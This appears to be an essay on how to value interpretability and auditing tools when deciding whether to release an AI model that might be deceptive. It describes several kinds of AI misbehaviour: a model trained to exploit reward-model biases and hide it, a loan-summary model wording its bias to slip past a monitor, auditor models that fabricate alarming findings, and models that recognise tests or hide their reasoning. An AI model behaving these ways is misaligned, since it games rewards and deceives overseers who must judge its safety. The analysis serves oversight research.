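If every behaviour is also equally likely and equally harmful, a tool's value is its average success rate multiplied by the harm avoided. The difference between two tools' success rates then measures how much more one is worth to this investigator. If finding a flaw avoids a loss of 100, adding scaffolded text completion to chat is worth 22.5 per flawed model, and adding honesty steering is worth −13.2.

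The investigator is allowed ten predictions, which makes its success rate harder to interpret. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random, without looking at the model, and include the correct one 71% of the time (10/14), which is better than the investigator did with any tool. The success rate is a useful measure only because the investigator has to come up with its predictions without seeing the list.

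Allowing ten predictions can also rank a vague tool above a precise one. Suppose one tool puts the right behaviour first in 40% of runs and misses it in the rest, while a second tool lists it in 58% of runs, with each of the ten positions equally likely. The second tool scores higher with ten predictions, but with only one it succeeds in 5.8% of runs, compared with 40% for the first tool.

Someone has to check the ten predictions. If each check takes effort $c$ and finding the flaw has value $G$, measured in the same units, then checking all ten predictions from a flawed model is worthwhile only when $10c$ is less than the success rate times $G$. Each check can take effort up to 5.8% of $G$ with scaffolded text completion, but only about 3.6% with chat alone. If many models have no flaw, these limits are lower.

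All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted flaw, so it doesn't measure how the investigator handles models without one. The investigator has to submit ten predictions whatever it finds, so it would presumably report ten flaws in a clean model too. An overseer deciding whether to deploy a model needs both columns of the likelihood table, but AuditBench provides only one, the equivalent of something like Tool A's 80% without its 10%.

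The missing false alarm rate could easily change the choice of tool. In the running example, the prior is 10% and the losses are 100 and 10. Suppose that the planted flaw is the kind of deception the overseer fears, that someone checks the investigator's report, and that the overseer holds the model if a predicted flaw seems real. Suppose also that the check confirms a flaw in a deceptive model only when the investigator has found the right one. If $f$ is the share of safe models held by mistake, scaffolded text completion is worth $4.8 - 9f$ and chat alone $2.55 - 9f$, or 0 if the result is negative. If both have Tool A's false alarm rate of 10%, they are worth 3.9 and 1.65. But the scaffolded tool loses its advantage if its rate is 25 percentage points higher than chat's.

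There is evidence that auditors will produce false alarms if nothing discourages them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, or separately for success on models with planted behaviours, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established.

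Rosu and Wang got better results from training an auditor when a judge compared pairs of investigations and half of the training targets were benign. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives, and they found that the benign targets were necessary to keep false positives low. The improvement carried over to AuditBench's models, which suggests that training an auditor can be an alternative to giving it a better tool.

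A blind game at Anthropic also includes benign models. A human auditor, working with an automated one, has to say which of five models are saboteurs. Three are saboteurs and two are benign. This design penalises auditors who flag every model, but two benign models are far too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. An auditor who wrongly flags 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time.

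### Finding a hidden motive

In Marks and co-authors' game, auditors had to find the motive behind a model's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The model had learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that described 52 biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An auditor won by discovering that the model knew it was exploiting the biases.

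In 2025, Anthropic tested an automated investigator on this game, giving it chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single investigator won 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often lost because it stuck to an early idea. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the win rate to 42% without any new interpretability tool.

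Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that SAEs helped in the 2025 game only when their training data included the invented documents. They suspected that such an SAE is a complicated way to search for incriminating data. A real overseer may not have that data, or may not know which part of it matters, so for their May 2026 test they trained both an SAE and an NLA on general data. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game.

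Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the target's training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to show one of its odd habits and applied the NLA to the response. The NLA's text described the habit as a known bias of reward models. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for particular biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

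A success rate of 12% to 15% could still be valuable if it is practical to repeat the audit many times and someone can recognise a correct report. Ten independent runs would include at least one success 72% to 80% of the time, compared with less than 26% for auditors without an NLA. Real runs probably miss some of the same things, so the actual chance would be lower.

The NLA's value depended on which training data auditors could search. When they could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA did help when they could search all the training data. Auditors did worse with all the data than with the pretraining data alone, because they tended to look for the cause in the later stages of training.

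A tool's value also depended on the question auditors were trying to answer. NLAs helped them find the underlying motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found. An NLA would therefore help an overseer who wants to retrain the model to remove the motive, but would add little for one who only needs a list of habits to block.

There are reasons for caution about these results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started the NLA as a copy of the target, so it inherited some information about the invented study, which its own training data never mentioned. A company auditing its own model could realistically do this, but an outside auditor couldn't without the weights. The results depended on the choice of layer, since explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give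 credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued. This seems fair, but it favours the kind of evidence NLAs provide.

A newer approach avoids training a separate tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use individual *neurons*, the small units that a model already contains. They compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original version to find the ones behind a planted behaviour. They report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in several kinds of test model, including models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger appears.

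Neurons could be more worthwhile than SAEs or NLAs even if somewhat less informative, because they need no extra training or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap found a similar trade-off in detecting harmful text, where neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. The auditing method needs the weights of both versions of the model, so it suits a developer checking its own fine-tuning better than an outside auditor. A fair comparison with the other tools would use the same target models and investigator for every tool, and include some models with no hidden behaviours.

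## Can the calculation guide a real deployment decision?

Researchers score auditing games against a known answer, which a company about to release a model does not have. But Anthropic, for one, already uses the kinds of tools tested in these games in its safety assessments.

### How interpretability enters release decisions now

A *system card* is the safety report that an AI company publishes with a new model. In its early 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" interpretability methods while assessing the model's alignment. The methods included activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs, which trace how internal features led to an output.

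NLAs produced one of the clearest findings. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's text mentioned the other language well before the model wrote anything in it. The text also suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. One prompt that led to a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so that word alone wasn't the cause. Following this lead, they found faulty training data that paired English translations of prompts with untranslated foreign-language responses.

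This helped the team decide what to investigate, but there is no sign that it affected the release. Anthropic also saw some increases in misaligned behaviour, including a greater ability to conceal sabotage, but reported that none was serious enough to affect its deployment assessment.

The audit also found evidence that the text alone would have missed. Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a measure of how often a model says it is being tested. But Anthropic adds, in a system card passage quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model can often tell tests from real use without saying so.

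Anthropic added a 24-hour window for alignment tests before making Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, available in internal agentic tools. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card, reports that interpretability tools regularly found signs of concealment and strategic manipulation in the model's activations while it was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed neither.

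Anthropic now scores such evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from a behavioural audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connected a state, such as awareness of being tested, to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6 for this awareness, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

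cheema's objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An overseer needs that estimate to know what a clean audit is worth. If the model behaved well only because it recognised a test, and did so in a random 43% of transcripts, the other 57% would still be good evidence. If it recognised exactly the tests that would have exposed it, a clean audit would be no evidence of safety. One way to measure the effect is to suppress the recognition, as researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

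In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and now favours work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

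These monitors could become more valuable without improving. For example, if the transcripts no longer contained any evidence, Tool A's added value would rise from 0.79 to 6.1 for the overseer whose reviewer reads them.

### What the published decisions leave out

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 has the outline of a value-of-information calculation but not the numbers. Its argument rests on prior expectations about the model, the results of the alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. These correspond roughly to a prior, a signal, and a check that the signal's likelihood table still applies.

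Anthropic gives its conclusions as verbal grades. In September 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company released the models anyway. Because Anthropic stated no threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the new grade was close to the level that would have stopped the release.

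No published release decision appears to state a prior probability of deception, the losses from each kind of error and the error rates of the interpretability tools. No developer appears to have reported stopping or delaying a release because of an interpretability finding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's risk judgments ultimately "a function of vibes", but agrees that most of the resulting decisions are good.

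Anthropic publishes error rates for some monitors of everyday use. In one method, Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after responding. The method relies on the model's own answer rather than a reading of its activations, so it isn't an interpretability tool. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

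Even these figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can itself be wrong. The method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so some of its apparent false alarms may be correct. This problem is harder for overseers of a release, because they have no trusted classifier to compare their tools with.

### What counts as deception?

The calculation requires a state that someone can label in at least some cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest in this sense.

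A behaviour that misleads people may be only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators, but it probably isn't reasoning about their beliefs as a bluffing poker player would. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the bias or just picked up a habit of wording. To find out, researchers would need to vary the situation and see how the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs.

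Another dispute is whether roleplay counts as deception. Researchers often induce deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario, which the model may treat as an instruction to play a character. One of Anthropic's earlier system cards has a section on a similar problem inside its models, "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". A prompt can also change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's answers elsewhere may be honest.

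These disputes can change a tool's measured error rates. Suppose researchers tested Tool A on 100 models that they labelled deceptive, and it caught 80. If 40 of the 100 were only playing a role, and Tool A caught 38 of those, then it caught 42 of the 60 strategic deceivers. Its miss rate for the models that matter would be 30% instead of 20%, and its value would fall from 6.1 to 5.1.

An overseer doesn't have to distinguish between two kinds of deception that lead to the same loss under every action, so the decision problem can treat them as one state. But Smith and colleagues have a good reason for separating strategic deception from other kinds, such as flattery. Developers can measure flattery with ordinary tests and train it away, whereas a strategic deceiver might behave well in those tests.

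Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the labelling problem, such as detecting statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They also think researchers can reasonably use a model's written reasoning to label the behaviour of current models. This method will become less useful if models keep doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

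Researchers can be more certain of the labels if they plant the flaw themselves. But Smith and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour doesn't establish why the model does it. Researchers have trained models to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears, and later work suggests this behaviour may be closer to a reflex than a plan. A detector that catches such a reflex may miss strategic deception.

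The planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises naturally. AuditBench's results varied greatly with how researchers trained the flaw into the model, and some probes were little better than chance when the text contained no sign of the behaviour. Both findings suggest that Tool A could miss more than 20% of naturally deceptive models, though nobody knows how many more.

False alarm rates may not transfer either. One jailbreak detector, designed for a 5% false alarm rate, flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users. If Tool A's false alarm rate rose in the same proportion, from 10% to 47%, the tool's value would fall from 6.1 to about 2.8. Overseers could estimate this rate on older models with long records of good behaviour, provided none of those models has successfully deceived them.

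### A prior for one new model

An overseer has one new model and a few predecessors, which differ from it in training and ability.

Suppose a company has released eight models and found none of them deceptive. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not happened in $n$ trials a probability of $1/(n+2)$, or 10% here. A common alternative, based on a prior proposed by Harold Jeffreys, uses $0.5/(n+1)$, or 5.6%. The decision threshold is 9.1%, so without a tool the overseer would hold the ninth model under Laplace's rule and deploy it under Jeffreys's. The eight cases give no reason to prefer either rule. Both rules also assume that a deceptive model would have been caught, but one that escaped detection would have been counted as honest.

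Here, the prior affects the choice between the tools less than it affects the choice to deploy. At a prior of 5.6%, Tool A is worth 3.5 and Tool B is worth 1.5, so Tool A is still better.

Companies can also base their priors on causal arguments instead of counts. The *Sabotage Risk Report* considers the incentives that training creates and how hard it would be to produce a coherently misaligned model. These arguments are relevant evidence, but two careful readers could reach priors that differ by a factor of ten.

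### Losses that are rare and very large

The miss cost of 100 in the running example is an average over everything that a deceptive model might do. Most deceptive models may do little harm, while a few cause a catastrophe. Suppose that a catastrophe loses 1,000,000, which is 100,000 times the loss from holding a safe model, and ignore smaller harms. The miss cost then depends on the chance that a deployed deceptive model causes one:

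| Chance of catastrophe if a deceptive model is deployed | Miss cost | Best action without a tool | Value of Tool A | Value of Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Deploy | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Hold | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Hold | 0 | 0.4 |

Few people would claim to know this chance to within a factor of ten. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends mostly on the largest figure. If an overseer considers the three rows equally likely, the average miss cost is 370, which makes Tool A worth 0.7 and Tool B about 3.6. A range for the cost ratio would be enough to rank the tools if the same tool were better throughout it, but here each tool is better in part of the plausible range.

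Developers also have more than two options in a real release. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos only to organisations that apply for access (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The step from holding a model to restricted access and the step from there to general release each have their own losses and threshold, so a finding too weak to stop a release might still be enough to restrict it.

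### Estimating a table from audit reports

Suppose researchers collect the tool's reports on 20 models labelled deceptive and 180 labelled safe, and no two reports are identical. If they treat each distinct report as its own signal, the tool will look infallible and appear to be worth 9, the value of perfect information, even if it wrote the reports at random.

Guo and colleagues avoid this by clustering similar texts. They split the cases into a training set and a held-out set, and use the training set to estimate the probability of each state in each cluster. They then calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do on the held-out cases with those probabilities. Random reports would score no better than the prior, on average, because the pattern in the training set wouldn't recur. They choose the clustering with the best held-out performance, provided that the gap between training and held-out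 results is small.

Choosing a grouping by its held-out score can make that score slightly too high, so calculating the final value on a third set of cases would be safer. More data would also help. Guo and colleagues apply the procedure to chest X-rays from a hospital database, but no overseer of AI models has a comparable source of labelled cases.

Clustering discards detail, so the grouped signal is a garbling of the original reports. How much value this loses depends on the overseer's options. For example, merging the "faint signal" and "silence" readings of the newer version of Tool A loses nothing for an ideal overseer who can only deploy or hold, but it does lose value for one who can also order the infallible audit.

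A unique finding is the hardest case. If one report in 200 describes a specific hidden trigger, no frequency can establish that report's value, and clustering will probably group it with vague suspicions. The overseer should test the trigger instead. In the language-switching case, the researchers could look for the faulty data directly, so they didn't have to know how often the NLA was right.

### When the likelihoods are only partly known

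Even after clustering, an overseer may doubt that the table applies to the new model. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, study decision-makers who know only some of the probabilities linking signals to states. These decision-makers can assign a probability to a set of states without dividing it among the members. If all they know is that an action's outcome lies in a set $C$, they value it at

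$$\phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\phi(u(x))\right)$$

where $u(x)$ is the payoff from outcome $x$, and $\phi$ is an increasing function that represents their attitude to unknown probabilities. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the result is the plain average of the payoffs. The more sharply its slope falls as payoffs rise, the closer the result gets to the worst payoff.

Suppose that after any reading from Tool A, the overseer gives 90% of the probability to the usual posterior and leaves the other 10% undivided between "deceptive" and "safe". When there is no alarm, the expected losses are:

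| Treatment of the undivided 10% | Deploy | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| Worst case | 12.2 | 9.8 |

An overseer who takes the average deploys the model, but one who assumes the worst holds it back. If there is no alarm, the overseer who assumes the worst will deploy only if the undivided share is below about 7.5%, while the one who takes the average will deploy even if it is as high as about 14%.

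Partial information can even have a negative value. Before using Tool A, the cautious overseer has a definite 10% prior and expects to lose 9 by holding. Afterwards, the worst case for holding is that the undivided 10% is safe, which raises the expected loss to 9.1 on average. Tool A is therefore worth −0.1, even though the overseer holds the model in both cases. This seems to be a reason to avoid assuming the worst more than a reason to avoid the tool. But Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite an experiment in which most participants who disliked unknown probabilities did put a negative value on information.

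Blackwell's theorem also has a proven counterpart for a broad class of such preferences. The counterpart compares signals through a *centroid*, a kind of average of the probabilities that are compatible with what is known. When all the probabilities are known, the counterpart reduces to Blackwell's theorem. An overseer still has to decide how much probability to leave undivided, because the theorem doesn't determine that amount.

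### How wrong can Tool A's miss rate be?

A simpler approach is to ask how far the table could be wrong before the decision changes. Let $m$ be Tool A's miss rate on the new model, and leave its false alarm rate at 10%. At the 10% prior, with losses of 100 and 10, following the tool has an expected loss of $10m + 0.9$ and holding every model has an expected loss of 9. Tool A changes the decision as long as

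$$10m + 0.9 < 9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m < 0.81$$

The overseer would therefore still be right to deploy when there is no alarm even if the tool's miss rate were 80%, four times the measured 20%. But the tool's value would be much lower, at 3.1 for a miss rate of 50% and 0.1 for 80%. Above 81%, an overseer who kept trusting the measured rate would do worse than one who ignored the tool.

Tool A looks robust here mainly because the prior of 10% is so close to the 9.1% threshold that very weak evidence of safety is enough to justify deployment. Other priors and miss costs leave less room for error:

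| Prior | Highest miss rate at a miss cost of 100 | At a miss cost of 300 | At a miss cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 57% | 17% |
| 10% | 81% | 27% | 8% |
| 20% | 36% | 12% | 4% |

Wherever the figure is below 20%, Tool A can't change the decision even if its measured rate is exactly right.

The same limits apply to an overseer who fears that the tool won't transfer at all. If Tool A can't detect natural deception, it will raise an alarm on 10% of deceptive models, just as it does on safe ones, so its miss rate will be 90%. At a miss cost of 100 and a 10% prior, following the tool is worthwhile if the chance of this failure is no higher than 87%. The limit falls to 23% at a 20% prior.

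The ranking of the tools is more sensitive to changes in their miss rates than the case for using Tool A is. If Tool B's measured rates hold on the new model, Tool B becomes the better choice once Tool A's miss rate passes 32%. If both miss rates grow by the same factor, Tool B becomes the better choice at a factor of 1.8, when Tool A misses 36% and Tool B 9%. If Tool A caught 16 of 20 deceptive models in a test, the 95% interval for its miss rate would run from about 6% to 44%. The whole interval is below 81%, so the test would support using Tool A over no tool, but it includes 32%, so the test would not show that Tool A is better than Tool B.

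A model that adapts to a tool can lower the tool's value, because the error rates measured on other models may no longer apply.

### Is it worth calculating anyway?

A release decision implies some of the numbers whether or not anyone writes them down, and this is the best argument for calculating. A company that deploys a model it considers 5% likely to be deceptive is acting as if a miss were less than 19 times as bad as holding back a safe model. Stating the figure lets other people dispute it. The overseer can also find out which inputs matter without knowing them precisely. In the table above, raising the harm assigned to a miss from 100 to 1,000 makes more difference than any plausible improvement in Tool A, so an overseer with a month to spare should probably study the harms before refining the tool.

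Calculating in advance would also show which findings could change the decision. Mowshowitz similarly asks Anthropic what result would have crossed the threshold in its biological risk tests. An audit plan could list the interpretability readings that would lead the company to hold the model, restrict it or investigate further. If the plan lists none, the company can skip the analysis or use the tool for something else.

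The best argument against using the calculation to guide deployment is that its inputs are so loosely constrained that they can justify almost any verdict. Tool A can change the decision in five of the table's nine cells. A company that wants to release a model could choose the lower prior and the smaller loss from a miss, both defensible, and present the result as mathematics. A verbal grade is also vague, but its vagueness is easier to see.

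The calculation can also undervalue exploration. Before the Opus 4.6 audit, nobody could have listed "mistranslated training data makes the model answer in Russian" as a state and assigned it a prior probability. An overseer who chose tools only by how much they help decide whether to deploy or hold a model would have given the NLA no credit for finding this problem. Google DeepMind's approach of judging interpretability by the problems it solves handles such a case better.

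The objection about loose inputs is stronger against publishing a single value for a tool than against publishing a break-even figure, which readers can compare with their own estimate. "Tool A is worth 6.1" depends on every input being right. A break-even figure lets readers judge the most doubtful input, the tool's miss rate, for themselves: "At a 10% prior and a cost ratio of 10 to 1, Tool A is worth following unless it misses more than 81% of deceptive models." Publishing actual values makes more sense for production monitors, because reviewers can check their results.
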